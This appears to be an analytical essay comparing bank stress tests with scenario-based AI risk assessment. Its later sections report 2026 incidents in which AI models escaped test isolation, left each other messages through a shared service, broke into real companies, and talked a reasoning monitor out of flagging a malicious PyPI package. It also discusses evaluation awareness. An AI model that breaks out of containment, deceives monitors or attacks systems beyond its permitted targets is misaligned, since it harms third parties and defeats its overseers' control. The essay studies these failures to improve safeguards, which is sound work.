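When a bank's requirement is based on the average of its last two annual results, each yearly change in the requirement is half the difference between results two years apart. If the results vary at random around a steady level, that difference is typically as large as the difference between consecutive results, so averaging halves the typical change in the requirement. The Fed also expects its reform to reduce volatility by about 50%. But if the bank becomes steadily riskier or safer, the differences build up over the two years, and averaging has less effect. If each year's change is lasting and independent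 of the last, averaging reduces the typical change by only about 30%.

Averaging also delays warnings. A bank whose capital ratio falls by 3 points in one test and 5 points in the next will have a buffer based on 4 points. If it has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion, it can operate for a year with $5 billion less capital than the latest test implies. Averaging is sensible if the larger fall came from an error in the loss model, but dangerous if the bank has just made a lot of bad loans.

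According to 鲍, Bowman said the reform keeps the test resilient by making it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk. The Fed does not expect overall capital requirements to change materially. Barr, who cast the only vote against the reform, warned that it would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks.

The 2027 and 2028 tests should show whether the new loss models initially lower capital requirements. They will be much less useful for judging whether banks are gaming the test, because successful gaming would make banks look healthier. To detect gaming, supervisors would have to check whether banks were moving into loans for which the Fed's models project low losses, and whether those loans later lost more than projected.

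### Separating the test from the capital requirement

In the September 2025 speech, Barr proposed that the Fed stop using the test to set buffers. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5%, and the largest trading banks would need more, under a rule linked to their trading risks. The Fed would then no longer have a legal reason to publish its loss models. It could change them quickly and run several scenarios a year, as it did on a small scale when Barr was vice chair. Those scenarios included high inflation in a stagnant economy and the failure of large non-bank counterparties.

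Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to stop using stress tests to set capital requirements, calling them an increasingly hollow exercise. Banking Dive reported that the Bank Policy Institute rejected Barr's plan as poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

The plan would remove most of the reward for gaming the test. Many banks have little to gain from gaming it now, because their buffers are already at the minimum, which no test result can lower. But fixed buffers would fit individual banks less well, as Barr conceded. A bank with unusually risky loans could have the same buffer as a safer one. In exceptional cases, Barr would let the Fed set a higher requirement for such a bank. Supervisors would have to make that decision and defend it against the bank's objections, whereas the present formula raises the buffer automatically.

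## How scenarios are used to assess AI risk

Developers of advanced AI also write scenarios of what could go wrong, and European Union law gives them a reason to do so. Each developer writes its own scenarios, estimates the harm itself and largely decides what counts as a bad result, whereas the Federal Reserve does all three in the American bank stress test.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. Signing the code is voluntary, but it offers companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

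The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Before such a company puts a model on the EU market, it has to go through four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks, and write scenarios for each of them.
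2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

A one-sentence requirement says that developers must write "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and lets them judge how many they need and in how much detail. It doesn't specify an attacker, a time period or a degree of severity, whereas the Fed's scenario for 2026 contains 364 numbers. Two developers could comply with scenarios that have nothing in common. If one reported a lower risk, a regulator could not easily tell whether it had a safer model or had imagined a weaker attacker.

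This freedom exists because AI models differ in what they can do and who can use them, whereas a recession hits every lender. A developer whose model anyone can download and strip of its safeguards needs different scenarios from a developer that keeps its model on its own computers and watches how customers use it.

The next step, which the code calls risk modelling, is to work out how a scenario would lead to harm and how much harm it would cause. This corresponds to the loss models in a bank stress test. Developers must use methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", and they must estimate a probability, which the Fed declines to do for the recession in its scenario. But the estimate can be a word, such as "moderate", and words are hard to add up when the developer has to decide whether all the risks together are acceptable.

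To make that decision, the developer defines risk tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer also adds a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed some of its capabilities, or someone gets around the safeguards. The margin has the same purpose as a bank's capital buffer, but the Fed calculates the buffer with a formula, while the code requires only that the margin be appropriate.

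| | Federal Reserve test | EU-wide bank test | EU code for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scenario | The Fed | European Systemic Risk Board | Each developer |
| Who estimates the harm | The Fed | Banks, under common rules | Each developer |
| Probability of the scenario | None given | None given | Required, but may be in words |
| After a bad result | Higher capital requirement | Supervisors decide for each bank | No release until the developer finds the risks acceptable |

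The code's reporting requirements resemble bank supervision more closely. Developers must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for going ahead, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that answers this seriously has to do something like a reverse stress test, in which it assumes its argument has failed and looks for causes.

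According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can show that it is similarly safe to a model that already complies or cannot find a qualified evaluator. Once the model is on the market, the developer must give a number of outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train its models on their tests without permission, and can delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases.

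These rules address a problem that finance had before 2008. The banks that created mortgage securities also paid agencies to rate them, and could design a security around an agency's published method to get the rating they wanted. An AI developer that chooses its evaluators and knows their tests has similar opportunities. The ban on training with the tests helps, but the developer still writes the criteria for selecting evaluators.

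### SaferAI's case for joining scenarios to estimates

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, makes the fullest argument for combining the two methods in AI. It divides the work into scenario building, which traces the steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives each step a likelihood and a severity. The paper argues that without scenarios, assessors tend to estimate whatever is easy to measure, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills, which does not measure harm, and that they need estimates to decide which danger to deal with first.

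One example from Touzet and colleagues is an event tree, a diagram that starts with one event and branches at each later question. In this example, a developer releases an AI model that lacks sufficient safeguards and can write very convincing phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords. The answers to three questions then determine how much harm follows. Touzet and colleagues give no probabilities, so the table uses invented ones to show how the calculation works.

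| Question | Answer that leads towards harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Do attackers adapt the model for cyberattacks? | Yes | 50% |
| Do existing defences detect the new method? | No | 20% |
| Do the attackers compromise critical infrastructure? | Yes | 5% |

If all three answers are unfavorable, the power grid could fail across a wide area. Multiplying the three numbers gives a probability of 0.5%. Other paths through the tree end in minor disruption.

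But the 5% has to be the chance that an attack reaches the grid once it has escaped detection, and an expert thinking of a typical attacker will probably give a different number. Suppose a tenth of the attackers are well funded. They escape detection 65% of the time, and then reach the grid 32% of the time. For the other attackers, the figures are 15% and 2%. Averaged over all attackers, these rates give the 20% and 5% in the table. But about a third of the attacks that escape detection come from the well-funded groups, so the correct figure for the last step is nearly 12%. The probability of the whole scenario is then about 1.2%, more than twice the first answer.

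Touzet and colleagues recommend several tools for this problem, including Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which factors influence which events, and each event has a probability for every combination of the factors that influence it. In the phishing example, arrows would run from the attackers' funding to both of the later steps, and the network would do the calculation above. The network's assumptions are easy to see, but the choice of arrows is a strong assumption that is hard to check.

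Another tool is a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one and lets the analyst set how strongly they are linked. Finance has used copulas for decades, and the Basel formula is in effect a simple one, with ρ as the strength of the link. An AI analyst who uses a copula also has to find a correlation parameter, with much less data than the Basel Committee had on company defaults.

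There are few records of AI disasters, so most of the probabilities have to come from experts. Touzet and colleagues describe a study in which researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. This links a test score to a real event, much as a bank's loss model links unemployment to defaults. But a bank can later compare its predicted defaults with the actual ones, while an expert's estimate for a rare attack may go unchecked for years.

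### What five other industries do

Touzet and colleagues also compared how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations handle risk. Each industry combines probability estimates with fixed tests that a system must pass, however unlikely the event they test for. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

Safety programmes differ widely in how much they rely on probability estimates. The US Navy's submarine safety programme certifies a hull only on evidence that inspectors can verify, not on probability estimates. Nuclear regulators require a power plant to survive a listed set of severe accidents, such as a major break in a cooling pipe, and also require its engineers to estimate the probability of thousands of other accident sequences. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island helped to establish the use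 of these estimates, because it was a chain of equipment failures and human errors that analysts working from fixed scenarios had struggled to predict.

Touzet and colleagues see finance as relying mainly on probability estimates, with supervisory stress tests as a backstop. They say the tests use worst-case assumptions to ensure a baseline of stability, but that description is too generous. The Fed's scenario is a severe recession, not the worst case, and some banks, such as Dexia, failed soon after passing a stress test. An engineer can demonstrate that an aircraft climbs on one engine, whereas a stress test shows only that a bank would survive if the scenario and the loss models were right.

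The bank tests are also evidence that scenarios can be useful for decisions without probabilities. The Fed has used its scenario to set capital requirements since 2020 without stating how likely the scenario is. This works because the Fed can express every loss as a fall in one ratio, and because history gives a rough idea of how bad recessions get. AI risk assessment has neither advantage, so the argument that scenarios need probability estimates is stronger for AI than for banks.

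Touzet and colleagues want the same mixture for AI, including firm guarantees against the most severe harms, but they concede that nobody can give such guarantees today. Developers do not design a model's inner workings part by part, so they cannot list all the ways it might fail, and a model may find ways around a safety rule. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. They suggest that, for now, developers estimate the risks, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with limits set in advance.

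### Developers' own threat scenarios

Under this proposal, the regulator would set the limits, most of which developers now set themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. A model at this level can, with suitable tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI both defined the level and assessed the model. The result obliged the company to add stronger safeguards before release, so self-assessment can produce results that are inconvenient for the developer. But outsiders learn less from it than from a bank stress test, because another company might define the level differently.

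The law has begun to influence these frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI applies the process to models it has released and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use, if those models might get around human oversight.

An accident two months later showed why unreleased models matter. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The AI agents were supposed to be separated from one another, but they left messages in a service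 that OpenAI used to store software components. They also reached the internet through this service, so its weakness defeated two separate barriers.

A full assessment just before release would have come too late. Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank had a similar gap, and the bank failed a year before its first stress test was due. The EU code requires lighter tests throughout a model's development, but the developer chooses when to run them.

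OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's revised approach. It relies on four layers of safeguards:

- alignment, or training the model to behave as its developers intend
- isolation, which limits the files, tools and networks that the model can reach
- blocking, which stops dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring, so that staff can investigate unusual behaviour and intervene

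The balance of safeguards changes as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to the public, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm by itself, so isolation and monitoring matter most. Employees then use the model outside its isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, blocking and monitoring.

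The company tests the isolation by having several of its strongest models work together to break out. An AI developer can attack its own safeguards and observe what happens, but a bank supervisor can't start a recession to see which banks survive, so the Fed has to calculate the outcome. The developer's test is limited because the developer also decides which attacks to try.

Real incidents fill some of the gaps. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses to send a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

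OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but in September most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The system now stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other kinds of misbehaviour, people still have to decide whether to stop it. A drill in which staff receive an ambiguous warning and must decide whether to halt an expensive training run would test that decision better than timing the shutdown.

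### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that standard "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

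A safety case begins with a claim, such as "this model cannot cause serious harm during training", and divides it into smaller ones: the isolation will hold, monitoring will detect an escape, and staff will be able to stop the model in time. Each needs evidence. A stress tester works in the other direction, starting with an event and following its effects to see whether the outcome is acceptable.

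Touzet and colleagues argue that this difference makes safety cases a poor way to discover dangers. A safety case's author looks for enough evidence to support the conclusion, and may stop when the argument seems convincing. If a claim is impossible to test, authors often replace it with a related one they can test, which may leave out some of the danger. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has suggested that authors should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

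This criticism applies less to a good safety case, whose author also has to list the conditions that would defeat each claim. The evidence can also include scenarios. But the developer has usually spent a lot of money on the model before writing the case and wants to continue. Banks that chose their own scenarios before 2008 had similar reasons to keep them mild.

### What a common scenario would add

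An outside authority could take this choice away from developers by giving them all the same scenario. The scenario might specify that criminals have stolen an employee's password at each company, that they have 30 days and $1 million to spend, and that the company's main monitoring system fails in the second week. Each developer would report what the criminals could do with its most capable model, which safeguards would stop them, and how quickly.

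The answers would be comparable, as the banks' results were in 2009, and the authority could combine them. If four of five developers planned to move their work to the same cloud provider when their own systems failed, the authority would notice a problem that none of the four could see alone. The Bank of England found a similar problem when it compared investment funds' plans to borrow with banks' plans to lend.

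The practical obstacles are considerable. Without an equivalent of the CET1 ratio, the authority would have no common measure for comparing stolen data at one company with a power cut caused by another company's model. Developers would learn from each test what to prepare for, so the details would have to change every time. The authority would also need experts. In 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier of AI.

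Developers could do many of the calculations for the authority under common rules, as banks do in the European stress test, because they know their own safeguards best. The rules would need to limit optimistic assumptions, for example by barring companies from counting safeguards they have not yet built.

OpenAI has moved some way towards outside testing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before release. According to the AI-assisted news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has also proposed thresholds that would apply to every developer. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold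 or how to pass the check. Without a common scenario as well, developers would be like banks that must all meet the same minimum capital ratio but can each choose their own recession.

### Lessons from bank tests

In a study for Microsoft, Judge examines what AI testing could learn from bank stress tests. Judge regards the tests as one of the most important regulatory innovations to come out of the financial crisis, but stresses that their benefits depend on the conditions in which regulators run them. The 2009 test benefited from unusual conditions. Regulators had temporary extra powers and public money for weak banks, and they could base the scenario on hardships the economy was already suffering.

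AI regulators usually have to imagine a disaster, so companies can more easily dismiss the scenario as far-fetched. Regulators could get closer to the conditions of the 2009 bank stress tests by starting from a real incident. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a regulator could have asked every developer to show whether its controls would have stopped the same sequence of events.

Judge also points out that banks run their own stress tests alongside the official one, which gives supervisors a separate view of how well a bank manages its risks. Developers' scenarios could serve the same purpose. Even a regulator that did not trust a developer's probability estimate could learn a lot from finding that the developer had never considered the theft of its model.

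The remedy for a bad stress test result is harder to apply to AI. A weak bank needs more capital, which absorbs losses from any cause, but a developer with weak safeguards may not know how to strengthen them, however much it spends. The regulator would then have to delay the release or restrict who can use the model, and the drawbacks of both grow as competitors advance.

The history of bank stress tests suggests that the supervisor also needs to be independent. The Fed funds itself, so it had more freedom to publish bad news than OFHEO, which supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and depended on Congress for its budget. A new AI regulator with a small annual budget and a few very rich companies to supervise would be closer to OFHEO's position.

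### Testing what AI could do to banks

In January 2026, members of the British Parliament called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system. The tests would assess whether banks and markets could withstand a shock that AI had caused or made worse, not whether AI models are safe.

Such a scenario might begin with many investment funds using the same AI model to manage their trades. The model misreads news, and the funds all try to sell the same bonds within minutes. The shared model is the common cause, and the forced sales then spread the losses to firms that do not use it. In another scenario, the company that supplies the model might have an outage, leaving several banks unable to process loans or detect fraud on the same day.

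A standard test of bank capital would miss much of this because it fixes the path of prices in advance. The Bank of England's system-wide exercises are better suited because they include firms' reactions. AI could even make part of the work easier, since a firm could run the scenario through a copy of its AI trading system and record how it responds, while a fund manager has to guess what he or she would do in a panic.

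The Bank of England's second system-wide exercise, on private markets, was not designed for this purpose and began a month before the MPs' call.

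## Do scenarios handle linked AI failures better than multiplied probabilities?

In the phishing example, multiplication gave 0.5% when the expert overlooked the link between the steps and 1.2% when the expert allowed for it. The error can be much bigger in arguments about AI that have more steps. The best-known of these is used to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity.

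### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. These systems can also make plans and understand how power would help them. He divides the route from such systems to an existential catastrophe (roughly, the permanent ruin of humanity's future) into six premises. The table gives the probabilities from the argument's first version, in 2021.

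| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some flawed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
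| 5. They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

Multiplying these numbers does not assume that the premises are independent. The rule for two events extends to any number of them:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

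Multiplying the probabilities is exact, however closely the premises are linked, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises. Errors arise when people estimate a premise without assuming that the earlier ones are true. Premise 5, for example, concerns a world in which developers have released flawed systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. An expert who pictures today's AI systems and controls will probably give too low a number. But the damage could also make premise 5 less likely, because governments that had just seen it might shut the systems down. To weigh these effects, the expert has to imagine that the first four steps have happened, which is hard to do for a world unlike the present one.

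Long chains have another weakness, which Carlsmith acknowledges. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise tends to lower the result. If six premises each deserve 95% but a cautious person gives each one 80%, the product falls from 74% to 26%. The number of premises is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examines a closely related argument with a different list of claims, including one that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. The same person could get a different final probability from each list.

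The product also covers only one route to catastrophe. One could happen even if some of the premises were false, so Carlsmith regards estimates based on the premises as lower bounds.

Carlsmith gives numbers anyway, mainly to make disagreements more productive. Two people who both call the risk "significant" may find that one means 2% and the other 40%, and that they disagree only about the third premise of his argument. They would not learn this from a stress scenario, because it assumes that the bad event has happened.

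### Three safeguards and one shared condition

Developers face the same problem on a smaller scale when they argue that several safeguards will not fail together. Suppose an AI system can do serious harm only if three safeguards all fail: its training to refuse harmful tasks, its isolation from the internet, and a monitor that watches what it does. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

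Now suppose a shared condition is present 10% of the time and raises each safeguard's failure rate to 60%. Each safeguard's overall failure rate is still 10%, so it must fail about 4.4% of the time when the condition is absent.

| | Condition absent | Condition present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular safeguard fails | 4.4% | 60% | 10% |
| All three fail | 0.009% | 21.6% | 2.2% |

The overall chance that all three safeguards fail is about 22 times what it would be if they failed independently, and nearly all of that chance comes from the shared condition. A developer that tested the safeguards only in ordinary conditions would see all three fail about once in 11,000 tests.

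Multiplication still works if each probability takes the earlier failures into account. Once the first safeguard has failed, the condition is probably present, so the second fails 38% of the time. If both have failed, the third fails 57% of the time. The product, 10% × 38% × 57%, is again 2.2%. But an expert who knows only that each safeguard fails 10% of the time is unlikely to guess 38% and 57% without first thinking of the condition.

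A correlation parameter would be of limited help, because pairwise correlations do not determine how often three safeguards fail together. The correlation between any two of these failures is about 0.31, but an analyst who knew this figure exactly could conclude only that all three safeguards fail between 0% and 3.8% of the time. The one-factor formula for bank loans avoids this problem by assuming a particular distribution for the shared factor.

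A scenario assumes the condition is present and gives the 21.6% without a correlation parameter, but it does not give the overall risk, which also depends on how often the condition occurs. If the condition is present only 2% of the time, and each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, all three fail together about 0.5% of the time instead of 2.2%, while the scenario result remains 21.6%.

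### What the scenario adds

Once a developer has identified the shared condition, it can choose better safeguards. Suppose it can afford a fourth safeguard that also fails 10% of the time. If the fourth is vulnerable to the same condition, the chance that all four fail is 1.3%, so adding it removes less than half the risk. If the fourth is unaffected by the condition, the chance falls to 0.2%. A developer that multiplied unconditional failure rates would get 0.01% in both cases and might buy the cheaper one.

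Writing the scenario also forces people to ask what each safeguard depends on, which can reveal that safeguards that seem separate may fail together. For example, if an AI model wrongly concludes that it is in a simulation where nobody can get hurt, this may defeat both a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and a training method that teaches it to avoid harm.

A regulator could also turn the scenario into a requirement, for example that all the safeguards fail together no more than 1% of the time when the condition is present. The developer in the example could comply by cutting each safeguard's failure rate in that condition from 60% to about 21%. The regulator would have to decide that developers should be able to survive the condition, but would not have to estimate how often it occurs. The Fed makes the same kind of decision about banks and a recession with 10% unemployment.

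However, the scenario method suits bank losses better than it suits safeguards. A bank's expected losses in a scenario can be added up however they are linked, but the chance that several safeguards all fail depends on the links between their failures. The 21.6% is 60% × 60% × 60%, which assumes that the failures are independent once the condition is present. If a second, unnoticed condition made the safeguards fail together, the figure could be as high as 60%. The calculation still assumes independence, but only within the scenario, where that assumption is more reasonable.

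A developer can avoid this assumption by creating the condition, running the AI model hundreds of times with all three safeguards in place, and counting how often all three fail. This measures the joint failure rate directly, including the effect of any links that nobody has thought of.

### Where AI differs from banking

The first difference is that banks hold capital, which absorbs losses from any cause. A bank that can survive a property slump therefore also has some protection against a war or a pandemic. AI safeguards are more specific. A filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack is useless if thieves copy the AI model and run it without the filter. So a developer would have to pass many more scenarios than a bank to justify the same confidence.

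Developers also have few records of losses, and none from which to estimate a figure like the 60% in the example. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook the dependencies between events. Staged tests provide some of the missing evidence. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for several developers, describes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* how it runs thousands of simulations before a release, usually within two or three days. But the simulations show only whether an AI model can break into a system, not how much damage a real attack would do.

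AI regulators also lack a history of comparable crises to guide their choice of severity, which the Fed had when it chose 10% unemployment. A regulator might therefore choose a scenario that every developer passes easily, or one that nobody could pass, which would amount to a ban on new AI models. It could start from real incidents, but extrapolating from a small incident is risky. For example, a bank supervisor who doubled the severity of the 2001 recession would still have had a scenario in which house prices rose.

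The hardest problem is causes that nobody has listed, because a scenario gives them no weight at all. Nuclear engineers have a simple method for this, the beta factor. They assume that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all its duplicates too. For three safeguards that each fail with probability p,

P(all three fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³

If p is 10% and β is also 10%, the result is about 1.1%, or 11 times the figure for independent failures. The beta factor is a correlation parameter in another form and has the same drawback, because engineers need records of past failures to estimate it. Nuclear engineers have decades of such records for pumps and valves, but an AI developer would have to guess. Even a rough guess of 5% or 20% would be more realistic than the zero implied by multiplying unconditional failure rates. Scenarios could cover the listed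 causes, and the guess could cover the unlisted ones.

Finally, AI models may detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently from how they would in real use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this detection "evaluation awareness".

### Detailed stories and the conjunction effect

A common objection to scenarios, drawn from psychology, is that adding details makes an event less probable but can make the story easier to believe. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The second group gave higher probabilities on average. This cannot be right, because every such flood in California is also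 a flood in North America. Professional forecasters made the same mistake about a Soviet invasion of Poland.

Scenarios about AI are full of details. A story in which criminals steal a password, disable a monitor and use an AI model to shut down a hospital may seem more likely than the statement that a developer's safeguards will fail. People who read many such stories could overestimate the risk.

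The usual reply is that a stress test gives no probability for anyone to overestimate. The Fed's scenario stands for a large family of severe recessions, and the Fed wants to know whether banks could survive one of them. It does not claim that share prices will fall by 58%, and the chance that all 364 numbers in the scenario will come true is practically zero.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A regulator with time for five scenarios has to leave out hundreds of others, and officials may choose the five that make the best stories. The problem also returns if anyone uses the scenario to calculate an overall risk. In the three-safeguard example, an official who has just read a vivid account of the shared condition might estimate that it occurs 10% of the time, when 2% would be nearer the truth. The estimate of overall risk would then be about four times too high.

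As a precaution, experts could estimate the probability of a condition, such as "an AI model under test can reach the internet", before anyone writes a story about what happens next. The scenario could also specify only a few conditions and leave the developers to work out the consequences.

People tend to underestimate a risk when the argument for it is a long chain of premises and overestimate it when the argument is a detailed story. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, since they depend on how the argument is written and not on the risk.

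### Whether the testing incidents of 2026 shared a cause

Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented company's computers and find a hidden piece of information.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first of the four. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

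- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the invented target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public store for code in the Python language. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
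- A research model that Anthropic uses internally scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenAI reported on 4 August that its AI models had exploited a real website in a test by Irregular, an incident separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. Meta reported its own case a day later. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed three incidents from May, in which its Gemini model guessed passwords or used login details it found in public. Irregular said the Google case involved the same security issues as the others (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security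 testing mishap*, 2026).

The table shows which conditions the companies had in common, according to their own statements, Irregular's and press reports.

| Condition | Companies |
|---|---|
| Irregular ran or built the test, and the internet was accessible by mistake | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google |
| The invented target had the same name as a real one | OpenAI, Google, one of Anthropic's incidents |
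| The instructions said that there was no internet access | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| The developer had reduced the usual safeguards for the test | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| The AI model's own behaviour was at fault | Anthropic says yes, Google says no |

The open internet connection was therefore a common cause. All four companies had relied on the same supplier, and no problem spread from one company to another or from one AI model to the next. If each company had put the chance of such an incident at 5% a year, and these chances were treated as independent, all four would be expected to have one in the same year about once in 160,000 years.

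Irregular and Anthropic disagree about how far the shared cause extended. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which an engineer's invented company name matched a real but little-known web address. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. If Irregular had left the internet open in several scenarios, replacing one would not fix the others. Anthropic's account is more convincing on this point, because neither the PyPI attack nor the search through 9,000 targets depended on the invented name.

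The companies also disagree about whether the AI models were to blame. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment and said that Gemini stopped once it had worked out that the systems were real. In July Anthropic had taken a similar view of its own incidents, calling them closer to an operational failure. By September, however, it had concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Google may be right, but Anthropic's change of view is a reason for caution about quick verdicts of this kind.

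Another incident that summer had a different cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given AI models internet access so they could work more like real attackers. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model used an access token that another developer's AI agent had left in public view. This was contagion on a very small scale, because one model's misbehaviour made another's easier.

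### What a common scenario would have revealed

Suppose a regulator had sent every large developer the same scenario in early 2026: "An outside company is testing your most capable AI model with its usual safeguards switched off. The model can reach the internet, although it has been told it cannot. Its intended target does not respond. What stops it from attacking somebody else?"

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. A stress test scenario would start with the failure of that layer. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, in order to measure what the AI model could do. The instructions did not limit where the model could look for the hidden information. Anthropic monitored tests mostly by running automated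 reviews of a sample of records afterwards. It had considered it safe to remove the filters "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so one misconfiguration exposed all the other gaps.

By comparing the answers, the regulator would also have learned that four developers depended on the same testing company for their isolation, which none of them could see from its own records. It would have been natural to ask Irregular the same question. Sabin cites a source familiar with the matter who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and were unclear about how to run tests that normally use the internet. If each side had been required to write down who was responsible for closing the connection, they might have discovered the misunderstanding before an AI model found the connection open.

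Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents and measured how its AI models behaved. In one exercise, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures are the AI equivalent of loss rates in a stress scenario. They show a clear improvement, and Anthropic could measure them without estimating how often a test environment will be misconfigured. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to the real world, because the recreated internet was a simulation and the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that it was.

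The company also checked which safeguards would have stopped the three main incidents. The filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught two but missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The same false account of the situation therefore defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor. Multiplying the failure rates of these two safeguards would have underestimated the chance that both would fail, and testing them separately would not have revealed the link.

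This is easier to see in hindsight. Before July 2026, a regulator asked to imagine an AI accident would more likely have described a brilliant escape or a theft by foreign spies than a badly chosen company name. Anthropic knows its models far better than any regulator does, yet its tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A reverse stress test might have done better. If the regulator had said only that an AI model under test had attacked a real company, and asked how this could have happened, one of the more obvious answers would have been that someone left the internet connected.

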